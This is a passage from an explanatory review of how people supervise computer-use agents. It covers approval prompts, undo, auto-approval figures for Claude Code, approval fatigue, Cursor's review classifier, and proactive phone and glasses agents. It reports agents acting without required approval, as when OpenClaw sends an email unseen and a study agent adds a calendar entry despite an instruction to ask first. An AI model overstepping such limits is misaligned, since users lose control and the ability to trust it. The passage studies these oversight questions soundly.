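| Moving a meeting and notifying the guests | Moving it back and sending a second notice | A check of the date and guest list, if many people are involved |
| Sending an email to the wrong person | An apology or a correction, though the person may have read it | Approval of the recipient, text and attachments |
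| Making a payment | Asking the recipient or the bank for the money back | Approval of the payee and the amount |
| Permanently deleting a file | Nothing, unless a copy exists | Approval, or a saved copy |

Whether a click can be undone depends on the context. Moving a meeting is reversible in a private calendar, but in a shared one it may send notices that the agent can't take back. The agent therefore has to work out the consequences of an action, and it can get them wrong.

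The screen may not show all the consequences of an action. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking page can show a new date although the airline hasn't processed the refund. After a rollback that looks complete, the user may still have to get a charge refunded.

Zhou's model measures the harm of a mistake only in time lost, so it can't determine when to check a payment. If an agent is 99% accurate and redoing a step takes ten seconds, the model gives little reason to interrupt, whether the step adds a product to a cart or transfers someone's savings. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and recommend compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Horvitz's threshold for a single action leads to a similar result, since it rises with the harm a wrong action would do.

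Checking only the irreversible actions need not take long. Suppose a run has fifty actions and only two, an email and a payment, are irreversible. If each approval takes ten seconds, approving those two takes twenty seconds, while approving all fifty takes more than eight minutes. The user can rely on undo for the other 48, provided someone checks the result before anyone relies on it.

Asking for approval doesn't prevent a mistake if the user approves the wrong thing, as most people did with the Japanese itinerary. Users can easily accept a request to approve "send email" without thinking. If the request shows the address, the full text and the attachment, they have a chance to notice a mistake, but they still have to compare these details with what they meant to send.

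Designers can also make some actions easier to undo. Eager's saved copies let users reverse changes to a stack of cards, and a recycle bin lets them recover deleted files. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a bank can schedule a payment for the next morning. Both delays give the user time to cancel, but the message or payment goes out later.

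## Which tasks people hand over, and how approval changes with experience

An agent that asks for approval before every payment and message protects only users who read what they approve. Surveys and user studies show which tasks people would hand over and when they want an agent to ask first. Companies that sell agents have begun to publish figures on how users' approvals change over hundreds of sessions.

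### Preferences across a hundred tasks

In 2019, Lubars and Tan, in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, reported a survey about 100 tasks, ranging from cleaning a house to diagnosing cancer. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each person considered one task and chose how much of it an AI should do:

1. Nothing. The person does the task alone.
2. The person leads and the AI helps.
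3. The AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation.
4. Everything, with no human involvement.

Half of the 992 usable answers came from people who imagined doing the task themselves, and half from people who imagined asking someone else to do it. Both groups chose the second option most often, and few people chose the fourth.

Lubars and Tan counted an average of 3.5 or higher as an overall preference for full automation, and no task reached it. Each average came from about five answers, and five answers can reach 3.5 only if at least three people choose full automation, so a task would fall short even if two of the five wanted to hand it over completely. People also disagreed widely about the same task, and cleaning one's own house was among the most disputed.

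Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability to do the task. The correlation was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 35% of the variation in people's answers. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity.

People's ratings of how important it was to understand the AI's reasons did not correlate significantly with their willingness to delegate. They may want reasons both for tasks they would delegate and for tasks they wouldn't. Nobody in the survey received an explanation, so it couldn't test whether one would have changed their minds.

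Lubars and Tan did not ask how repetitive each task was, and their closest question was how much time or effort it took. The answers did not correlate significantly with delegation either. Two tasks suggest that enjoyment may matter more. Scheduling an important meeting with co-workers, much like the job Kozierok and Maes gave their agent, scored 3.0 for delegation, while reading bedtime stories to one's child scored 1.8. People had similar trust in an AI's ability to do the two tasks (3.6 and 3.2 out of 5), but they were far more motivated to read the stories than to schedule the meeting (4.8 against 2.6). However, only about five people rated each task, and across all tasks the link between enjoyment and delegation was too weak to be reliable.

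The survey also predates today's computer-use agents, so people had to imagine most of the help they were judging.

### Finding a file and sending an email

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) surveyed 64 students, mostly in computer science, about how they liked to share work with automated systems, then had twenty computer science undergraduates use a real agent. Only 6% of those surveyed preferred to delegate everything, and 5% preferred to do everything by hand. Most wanted either to share control (42%) or to do most of the work themselves with occasional help (33%).

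The twenty participants then spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. None had used it before. Each did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
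|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to participants first. All 20 named this as a risk, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. They wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any other task.

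Participants' wish to check the result afterwards did not differ significantly between tasks, but with a schedule or a recommendation, unlike an email, they were content to wait until the agent had finished. They seem to have distinguished between work they could inspect before using it and an action, such as sending an email, that had already affected someone else.

Pochampally and colleagues call the participants' reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without their authorisation, even if it did the job well. One participant had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review because they might have wanted to add or leave out something. The participant gave that instruction before the email existed, so they had agreed to send an email but hadn't approved its text.

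Participants also regretted a harmless action by the agent. Eight were surprised to find that it had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. They could delete the file, so a notice would probably have been enough.

Some of the dissatisfaction with the email may have been about its quality, since that task also had the lowest success rating. Participants all did the tasks in the same order, and the agent had already surprised them by the time they rated how much they wanted to be asked. That rating might have been lower if the agent had shown them a draft.

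Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust because an action is irreversible and visible to others, not because the stakes are high. They base this on comparing the email with the assignment, which they had classed as the highest-stakes task. But OpenClaw only identified the right file for the assignment, so participants could check its answer before anything was submitted. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that high stakes alone don't make people demand approval. If the agent had submitted the assignment, participants might well have objected as strongly as they did to the email.

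### Novices with commercial agents

Asking users when they want to be asked doesn't help if they can't tell what the agent is asking. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reviewed the advertising for 102 products sold as AI agents, then tested whether beginners could use two of them as advertised. None of the 31 participants had used such agents before, though most used chatbots often. Each did two twenty-minute tasks with Operator or Manus while thinking aloud.

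Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple. They then rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a three-day holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Decide how to spend $2,000 on personal development | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Make slides for a ten-minute talk | 69.8 | 90.6 |

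Each score comes from only 9 to 13 people. The gap is largest for slides, which is consistent with presentation websites often blocking Operator during the sessions.

Shome and colleagues identified five barriers behind these mostly favourable scores:

- People didn't know what the agents could do or how much detail to give. Some typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole job.
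- The agents expected trust they hadn't earned, for example by asking people to sign in to their accounts.
- They didn't adapt to how much each person wanted to be involved. Several people wanted to pause or stop an agent, and some thought it would be quicker to start again than to get it to revise its work.
- Their progress reports were hard to read. Some people wanted only the final result and others wanted updates, but both groups had trouble finding the important steps.
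- The agents often failed to recognise that they were stuck.

These barriers can combine when an agent hands control to the user. Operator asked people to "take over" the browser so that they could sign in to a slide-making website. One participant misunderstood the purpose of this control, thought they were being asked to make the slides, and complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

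Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without an error message. Some people didn't notice that it had failed, and others blamed their own computer or lack of knowledge. Misplaced blame could lead users to keep trusting an agent that doesn't work, or to give up too soon on one that a website has restricted.

People also preferred to make some choices within tasks themselves. Many wanted to pick their own flights because their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times depended on each other and were hard to put into words. For them, choosing a flight was easier than writing instructions for choosing one.

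Shome and colleagues did not compare using the agents with doing the tasks by hand, so the study doesn't show whether delegation saved time. Planning a holiday or writing a talk also differs from copying forty subject lines, a task the user can describe in a one-sentence rule. The first barrier might be lower for repetitive work, but an agent that froze would cause the same confusion.

### What people expected to stop watching

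A study with a simulated agent shows more clearly when people expect to supervise. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with twenty employees of a large technology company who had used such agents or knew about them. Participants typed requests in a chat window and watched the agent work on a website. As in the Turvy study, a hidden researcher was playing the agent, a method known as Wizard of Oz. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sessions, so the two papers don't confirm each other independently.

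Each participant did six tasks on either a holiday-rental website or an online shop. The researcher did one task correctly, got stuck in a loop on another and chose the wrong option on a third. One request was ambiguous, and the last two tasks involved making a purchase and contacting someone.

Participants wanted to be able to see the agent's actions on the screen. But they generally agreed that in real life they wouldn't watch them all, because if they had to watch, the agent would save them little time or energy. They wanted to hear about decisions the agent had made for them, not about every obvious click. Several pointed out that an interrupt button is of little use to someone who isn't watching.

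They also described what would make them supervise more closely:

- They wanted to give explicit permission for irreversible actions. One was happy for the agent to log in and enter the payment details as long as it stopped before the final click.
- They wanted more detail on unfamiliar websites. One would want to register a new bus card step by step, although little was at stake, because they had never done it before.
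- They thought a plan was most useful for long tasks, risky tasks and tasks the agent hadn't done before.

A familiar, harmless job that the agent has already done several times needs the least supervision. Much repetitive work fits this description. One participant wanted to specify the exact steps of a website routine, then have the agent carry them out and perhaps report back at the end.

Another predicted that people would stop hesitating over small purchases such as pizzas once the agent had handled a few correctly, but would remain cautious about expensive ones. Extending trust this way is sensible as long as the first few orders are a fair sample of what can go wrong. Like the rest of the findings, this is a prediction about how people would behave, made after watching an agent for a single session.

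### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports what users did over a longer period. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. They can also interrupt the agent at any time.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
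| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures differently, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate almost doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred.

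The higher interruption rate among experienced users doesn't show that they object to more of what the agent does. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with auto-approval on, the same user has to interrupt. Suppose a beginner objects to ten turns in a hundred, refusing an action in five and interrupting the other five. Later, with auto-approval on, the same person objects to nine turns and interrupts all nine. Interruptions have almost doubled, although objections have fallen. To rule out such a shift, Anthropic would need to count refusals and interruptions together, and to separate sessions with auto-approval from those without it, because the 9% covers both kinds of session.

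People interrupt Claude Code for many reasons besides catching a mistake. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude Code was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons.

The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have auto-approved more than others even in their first week. The comparison covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the increase comes from people changing their behaviour.

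### How far the figures apply to other users

These figures come from Anthropic, which develops the agent, and nobody outside the company can check them against the original records. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that customers trust its agent and supervise it well, but it acknowledges several weaknesses in the data, including that beginners' approvals partly reflect the default setting and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

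Programmers are also unusual because they can check an agent's work by running the code, comparing it with the previous version and reviewing it before release. Someone who delegates a message or a booking usually can't check the result in these ways. Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Usage by Anthropic's own employees provides some evidence that giving the agent more freedom can go with better results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits with people stepping in less because the agent needs less help. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the product better than almost anyone.

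In records of individual actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more freedom. The first reason doesn't involve trust, so people may be checking less only because there is more to check.

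An agent can reduce this burden by asking for help at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. As with Morae's pauses, these figures don't measure how many of the questions were necessary.

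### What a 93% approval rate can hide

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The figure is second-hand but plausible, since most of a good agent's requests are sensible. People often cite it as evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them.

The percentage alone can't establish this. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 are for actions they would not want:

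| | Careful user | Tired user |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Good requests refused | 25 of 950 | 65 of 950 |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The careful user stops 90% of the bad actions and the tired user stops 10%, but their approval rates are identical, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. The tired user refuses bad requests only slightly more often than good ones, so the prompts give that user almost no protection.

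Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has tried to reduce approval requests. In its Auto-review mode, a classifier program examines actions that existing rules don't cover and blocks about 4% of them. It sends its reasons to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the job. According to Cursor, the software interrupts the user at least once in only about 7% of chats in this mode. This figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 9%, which counts people interrupting the software.

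With fewer approval requests, users can give each one more attention, but they rely on the classifier to flag the right actions. Cursor's figures, like the approval rate, are self-reported. A low rate of interruptions is reassuring only if the classifier rarely lets a harmful action through.

### Learned trust or fatigue?

The rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% has two plausible explanations. People may have learned that the agent is reliable on their tasks and stopped making checks that rarely find anything. Or they may have grown tired of the requests and switched approvals off without good reason to trust the agent.

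Three findings support the idea that users approve more because they learn to trust the agent: approval increases gradually, experienced users still interrupt, and Anthropic's employees needed fewer interventions as results improved. Less supervision can also be reasonable when the agent is accurate and its mistakes do little harm, as in the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. But fatigue could also build up gradually, and people who no longer read requests may still interrupt an agent that is obviously stuck.

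Both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone who has approved 300 harmless requests in a row has learned something about the agent and has probably also stopped reading carefully. That person may be right to auto-approve edits to a draft but not deletions, because a long run of good edits is weak evidence of how the agent handles deletions.

People can check an agent's work poorly even before fatigue sets in. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who had never used the agent approved wrong travel itineraries when the errors were hard to spot. If beginners in Claude Code also miss most bad requests, turning off approvals removes little protection. A study of fatigue therefore has to measure how well people check both at the start and after hundreds of sessions.

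Several measurements would help to separate the two explanations:

| What to measure | If people have learned when to trust | If people are tired of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of deliberately planted bad requests | Stay high when people still review requests | Fall as people see more requests |
| Time spent on each request | Longer for risky or unusual actions | Short for all actions |
| Which actions people auto-approve | Those the agent does well or that are easy to undo | Those that produce the most requests |
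| Behaviour after a serious mistake | A return to manual approval for similar actions | Little change |
| Effect of sending fewer requests, with the same agent | Little change in auto-approval | Less auto-approval |

Anthropic's post reports none of these. The last would be the most direct test of fatigue. A company could randomly assign new users to one of two versions of the same agent, one that asks about every action and one that asks only about risky actions. If the first group switched to auto-approval much more often, the number of requests would probably be the cause. The company could then plant the same harmless but clearly wrong requests in both versions after one week and after three months, to see which group still caught them.

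An agent that asked for approval only before risky actions might make very few requests. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The share would probably be higher for an agent that mainly sends messages or makes purchases. Claude classified the actions, and any that it wrongly classed as reversible would go ahead without a request.

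## Agents that act on what they infer the user wants

Claude Code users have already told the agent what they want, so when they're asked to approve an action, they can compare it with their instruction. Other agents watch what a person does and propose tasks the person hasn't asked for. Eager could do this once the user had started a loop. Newer research agents try to predict the next task from weeks of ordinary phone use, where one action may have little to do with the next.

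### From recorded taps to a suggestion

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, describe an agent for Android phones that works in five steps:

1. The phone records each tap, swipe and typed entry, with screenshots from before and after.
2. A model that can interpret images describes each action in a sentence, such as "In Maps, tap the search bar to find a restaurant".
3. A language model splits the stream of descriptions into separate intentions and puts each into words. A search in Maps followed by a few taps in a taxi app becomes "find a nearby restaurant" and "book a ride".
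4. Another model predicts the next intention from the user's last 50, the time and a written profile of the user.
5. The prediction appears as a suggestion when the user next wakes the phone. If the user accepts it, the agent carries it out by tapping and typing, guided by a record of how the user did something similar before.

The third step greatly improved accuracy. A model that predicted from the summarised intentions named the right category of task 50% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the same model was retrained to predict directly from the descriptions of individual actions.

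The researchers' dataset contains 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions across 52 apps. Only 13,149 of the intentions come from real phone use, by 90 people whose recorder prompted them to say what they were doing each time they switched apps. Language models generated the rest, but the tests used only the real records. The best model correctly predicted the category of the user's next intention 54.2% of the time, choosing from about 120 categories. That is far better than random guessing, but a category such as "order food" doesn't specify the restaurant or the dish. When the agent also had to carry out its own prediction on a simulated phone, the best version succeeded 22.7% of the time.

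Suppose the phone makes forty suggestions a day and the user accepts every one in the right category. Assuming that all the successes are among those, the two percentages give this count:

| Suggestion | Number in a day | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | 18 | Reads it and dismisses it |
| Right category, task completed | 9 | Accepts it and saves some time |
| Right category, task not completed | 13 | Accepts it, then has to do the task by hand |

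Reading forty suggestions at three seconds each takes two minutes. If each of the 13 failed attempts wastes another ten seconds, the user spends 250 seconds in total, so each of the nine completed tasks must save at least 28 seconds to make up for it. Checking the weather by hand takes less time than that. If the agent completed all 22 tasks in the right category, each would have to save only about five and a half seconds.

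Yan and colleagues report that a confidence threshold of 0.60 removed unreliable suggestions and raised the success rate of those that remained. Their prediction models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably guess better.

### How much of phone use is routine

Better models help only as far as people are predictable. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for predictable behaviour in two months of Android records from 91 people. They distinguish preferences that users leave out of a request from routines that users never mention. For example, a user might type "order a coffee" without naming the shop they always use. If a user routinely checks the weather at seven every morning, the agent could offer the forecast without being asked.

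The researchers used the first 80% of each person's records as history and searched the rest, about 4,000 records, for behaviour that the history could have predicted. Annotators confirmed 775 preferences and 215 routines, roughly 19% and 5% of the records searched. Some people had no clear routine. About 15% of the routines were sign-ins, and setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts each made up about 9%. The share of records counted as routines depends on how much evidence the researchers required, but the results suggest that an agent that waits for clear routines will have few chances to help, often with tasks that take only seconds.

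Omitted preferences are more common and also safer to guess. A user who has asked for coffee knows that an agent is working and has a reason to check what it ordered.

Some researchers want a general user model, which would represent a person's goals, habits and preferences in a form that many programs could use. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Omar Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a structured representation of this kind. Act2Intention uses a simpler profile, a paragraph that a language model writes from the user's past intentions. In one of the paper's examples, the profile describes someone who often checks the weather in several cities as a possible outdoor enthusiast, although a courier might check it just as often.

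A mistaken sentence in a profile can distort suggestions in every app that uses the profile, whereas a mistaken rule in Eager spoiled only one loop. Because the profile is in plain language, a user could in principle read it and delete the sentence. Yan and colleagues did no user study, so they don't show whether people would do this or whether it would improve the suggestions.

### Proposing first, then acting

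*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone for testing agents that must ask before they act. In the opening example, a user has a half-finished shopping list when a roommate texts that the soap has run out. While the agent is observing, it can read the apps but change nothing. At each turn it either waits or sends the user a proposal, such as adding soap to the list. If the user accepts, the agent gets full access to the apps and works alone until it finishes. If the user rejects the proposal, the agent goes back to observing.

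The researchers ran 143 tasks and scored how many proposals the user accepted as well as how many of the user's goals were complete at the end. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
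| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |

Either the acceptance rate or the completion rate alone would be misleading. The simulated user accepted proposals from Qwen, a model small enough to run on a phone, almost as often as those from Gemini, but Qwen completed less than half as many tasks. It often identified what the user wanted but failed to do it. Claude and Gemini completed the same share of tasks, but Gemini interrupted the user 50% more often, and the user accepted fewer of its proposals.

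Another language model, GPT-5-mini, played the user in this test instead of a person. It moved from screen to screen as a person would, with instructions to reject vague or mistaken proposals. Nathani and colleagues found that the assistants ranked the same way when other models played the user. However, they acknowledge that a simulated user doesn't get tired or distracted, or come to trust an agent so much that it accepts proposals without checking them. The 78% acceptance rate therefore shows how well Claude's proposals matched the goals of a strict and attentive simulated user, but doesn't predict how often people would accept proposals in general or bad ones in particular.

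### Twenty people judge unrequested help

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked people about *ProAgent*, an assistant that monitors the user's surroundings instead of the screen. It runs on smart glasses and a phone and offers information unprompted, such as the next train's arrival time as the user approaches a station. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked the moments when they would have wanted help. They then rated the help that ProAgent generated from such recordings.

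Of the twenty participants, 85% were satisfied and said they would use the system in daily life. Three quarters found the help useful, and three quarters said it was not intrusive. However, the participants were judging examples and had not used the system for an extended period or been interrupted by it while busy.

Participants disliked systems that asked whether they needed help and preferred ones that just gave the arrival time or the price comparison, which weakens the case for always asking first. Reading a question takes about as much attention as reading a train time, and displaying the time changes nothing that the user would have to undo. Asking permission matters more when the agent is going to buy the ticket.

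Some participants also welcomed help they had not marked as wanted, such as a reminder to get up after sitting for too long. Any test that compares suggestions with what people did or said they wanted can therefore count welcome help as a mistake. Act2Intention counts a prediction as wrong if the user went on to do something else, so the 18 wrong guesses in the daily count may include a few that users would have found useful.

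### Correct work, unwanted initiative

An agent can guess the right task and do it well, yet take more initiative than the user allowed. Pochampally's participants objected when OpenClaw sent an email they hadn't seen, but the email's quality may have been part of the reason. Oh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the agent's work correct throughout.

Thirty people, mostly students and all familiar with language models, read four records, each covering a week of interactions between an agent and its user. They imagined themselves as the user and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. In the paper's example, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent always to get confirmation before it adds a review session to the calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a suitable session in a free slot without asking, then reports what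 it has done. A mismatch can also occur when the user has told the agent to go ahead and it keeps asking for approval.

| Agent's behaviour at one rating and the next | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Matched the user's preference, then matched it again | +0.17 |
| Matched, then violated | −1.86 |
| Violated, then matched | +1.27 |
| Violated, then violated again | −0.44 |

When an agent matched the user's preference, violated it and then matched it again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant wrote of another agent that there had been no major harm, but "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested."

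The averages in the table combine records of agents that repeatedly acted without required approval and records of agents that asked needlessly. Trust fell in both kinds, so at least in these records, acting without approval lowers trust even when nothing goes wrong.

A second test shows that people mind an agent acting without required approval more than they mind needless questions. Participants chose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about approval but left a small gap in its work, and an agent that did complete work but did not follow those wishes. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that asked first, despite the gap. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, 15.0% went to the agent that did so, and the rest went to the agent that asked an unnecessary question but did complete work.

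The calendar entry was correct, so the user had no reason to lose trust in the agent's scheduling. But the user also learned that the agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. The next such instruction could concern a payment, so the user has good reason to trust the agent less with that. A single overall rating can't show whether the user lost trust for this specific reason or dislikes the agent in general.

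The participants only read about the agent and lost no time or money to it. The user in the records had also stated a preference, and in the example repeated it. An agent that acts on inferred intent often has no stated preference to violate. People might forgive it more easily for misjudging a preference they never expressed, or they might object more to its presuming to know what they wanted. The experiment can't show which.

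Oh and colleagues also tested agents in a simulation, where two language models judged how far the user would trust them. Claude Opus 5 took the user's preferred level of initiative in only 52.4% of cases, yet the judges rated it above 4.5 out of 5 for both understandability and competence. The human participants read different records, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a simulated user's ratings would reflect the damage overstepping does to a person's trust. The agents in the simulation also often did too little, making no valid attempt at 77% of the tasks the user had delegated outright.

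### Guesses the user never sees

When a user gives a full instruction, they know what the agent is supposed to do. But if they only type "order a coffee", they may not realise that the agent has guessed the shop, the size and the milk. Peng's blind and low-vision participants rarely knew that their agent had made a choice for them, and a sighted user who is looking at another window is similarly unlikely to notice.

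Users can more easily catch a wrong guess if the visible prediction separates what they asked for from what the agent added. For example, "Large oat latte from the station café" looks like a summary of the order, while "Coffee, as you asked. Guessed from earlier orders: large, oat milk, station café" shows the user which words to check. The closest thing to a test of this is Morae, whose pauses helped people get more of the choices they wanted. PersonalAlign measures how well agents fill in missing preferences, but Lyu and colleagues built the benchmark from past records, so it can't show whether a user would notice a wrong guess.

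### The right steps towards the wrong goal

Yan and colleagues gave the agent the user's true intention instead of its own prediction, to separate mistakes about the user's goal from mistakes in carrying out the steps. The agent's success rate rose from 22.7% to 47.6%.

The agent guessed a usable goal in about 48% of cases (22.7/47.6), assuming that a wrong goal always leads to failure and that tasks with correctly guessed goals are no easier than the rest. Out of 100 attempts, it would then have had the wrong goal in 52, had the right goal but failed to carry it out in 25, and succeeded in 23. The second assumption may be wrong, because the most predictable tasks are probably also the simplest. If so, the agent guessed a usable goal in less than 48% of cases.

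A mistake about the user's goal is harder to find in an action trace than a mistaken step. Suppose a user looks up flights to Rome twice in one week to check prices for a friend, and the agent infers that the user wants to go there. It picks sensible dates, finds the cheapest fare and fills in the passenger's name correctly. Readers of Magentic-UI's traces accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed logical, and here every step is logical. Approving the steps one by one wouldn't help much either, because each is right for the trip the agent inferred.

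The user needs to see the inferred goal and the evidence for it before the agent starts, as in "You searched for flights to Rome on Monday and Thursday. Shall I book one?" They also need to be able to change the goal. In Nathani's simulation, the user can only accept or reject a proposal. Yan and colleagues suggest letting people revise it as well, but have not built or tested this. As a rough estimate from their comparison, perfect revision would double the success rate, but more than half of the attempts would still fail because of errors in the steps. To catch and reverse those errors, the user would need the checks and undo functions that other agents offer.

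### When the user doesn't answer

Someone who has asked for help is usually waiting for a reply, but an unrequested proposal may arrive while the user is driving or in a meeting. If the user doesn't answer, they may not have seen it, may not have decided or may not want it.

In a simulation by Nathani and colleagues, the agent could read a new email in full while the user saw only a shortened notification, so a proposal based on the email could arrive before the user knew what the email was about. The simulated user often ignored such proposals and went to look for itself. It did this with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model.

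Of the proposals from Claude that the simulated user first ignored, the user later accepted 30%, rejected 5%, and had not answered the rest when the simulation ended. Requiring an explicit yes keeps the agent from taking silence as consent and acting on all of them, and leaving proposals open keeps it from taking silence as refusal and dropping the 30% that the user turned out to want. The researchers also note that the agent could have waited until the user had read the email. Their test shows that these rules are workable, though only with a user that never forgets a pending proposal.

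An agent can also prepare work without putting it into effect, so no harm is done if the user doesn't respond. Oh and colleagues asked participants about help that an agent would prepare overnight for review in the morning. Participants accepted this help in 97.8% of cases, even though the draft needed correcting, but accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it would have competed with what they were doing at the time. Interruption and the use of scarce computing time both contributed to that difference. But even when immediate help would have taken only ten minutes to review and delayed nothing, 64.4% of answers favoured the overnight version. Like the trust ratings, these are choices about written scenarios.

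### The privacy cost of watching

To guess what someone wants, an agent has to observe them before anyone knows whether it will be useful. Act2Intention's records include screenshots and typed text. The volunteers themselves switched on the recorder, and the phone's manufacturer removed private information before the researchers saw the data. An agent in daily use would have no such screening unless its designers built it in.

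Nathani and colleagues limit what their agent can observe by giving it a list of events, such as "opened an email", instead of pictures of the screen. This hides whatever else is on the display, but the agent still receives the full text of incoming messages, including the roommate's. They also argue that such agents should run on the user's own device, but in their tests the three models small enough to do so completed between 3% and 18.5% of the tasks, compared with 35% to 42% for the large ones. They suggest, but have not tested, a compromise in which a small model observes on the phone and a large model elsewhere receives data only after the user accepts a proposal. Accepting would then also mean agreeing to send data off the phone, so the proposal should state what the agent will send.

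Correcting an agent can add to what it stores about the user. If a ProAgent user says they don't care about the bus times at a certain stop, the system stores the stop's location and the fact that the user tends to walk past it. Such feedback reduced false alarms by 5.8% in tests on the recordings, so the user is interrupted less often, but the system keeps a more detailed record of their movements.

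Undo is weak protection against unwanted recording, because a user can delete a stored screenshot but can't take back one that has already gone to another company. Users need to be able to see and control the recording before that happens, through a clear sign that the agent is recording, a way to pause it and a list of what it has stored. Yang and colleagues suggest lights or sounds on the glasses to warn bystanders, who are recorded without having agreed to it, but they report no test of whether people notice the signals or object. They found that 85% of participants would use ProAgent, but this doesn't show whether the public would accept such observation, because every participant had already volunteered to record hours of daily life.
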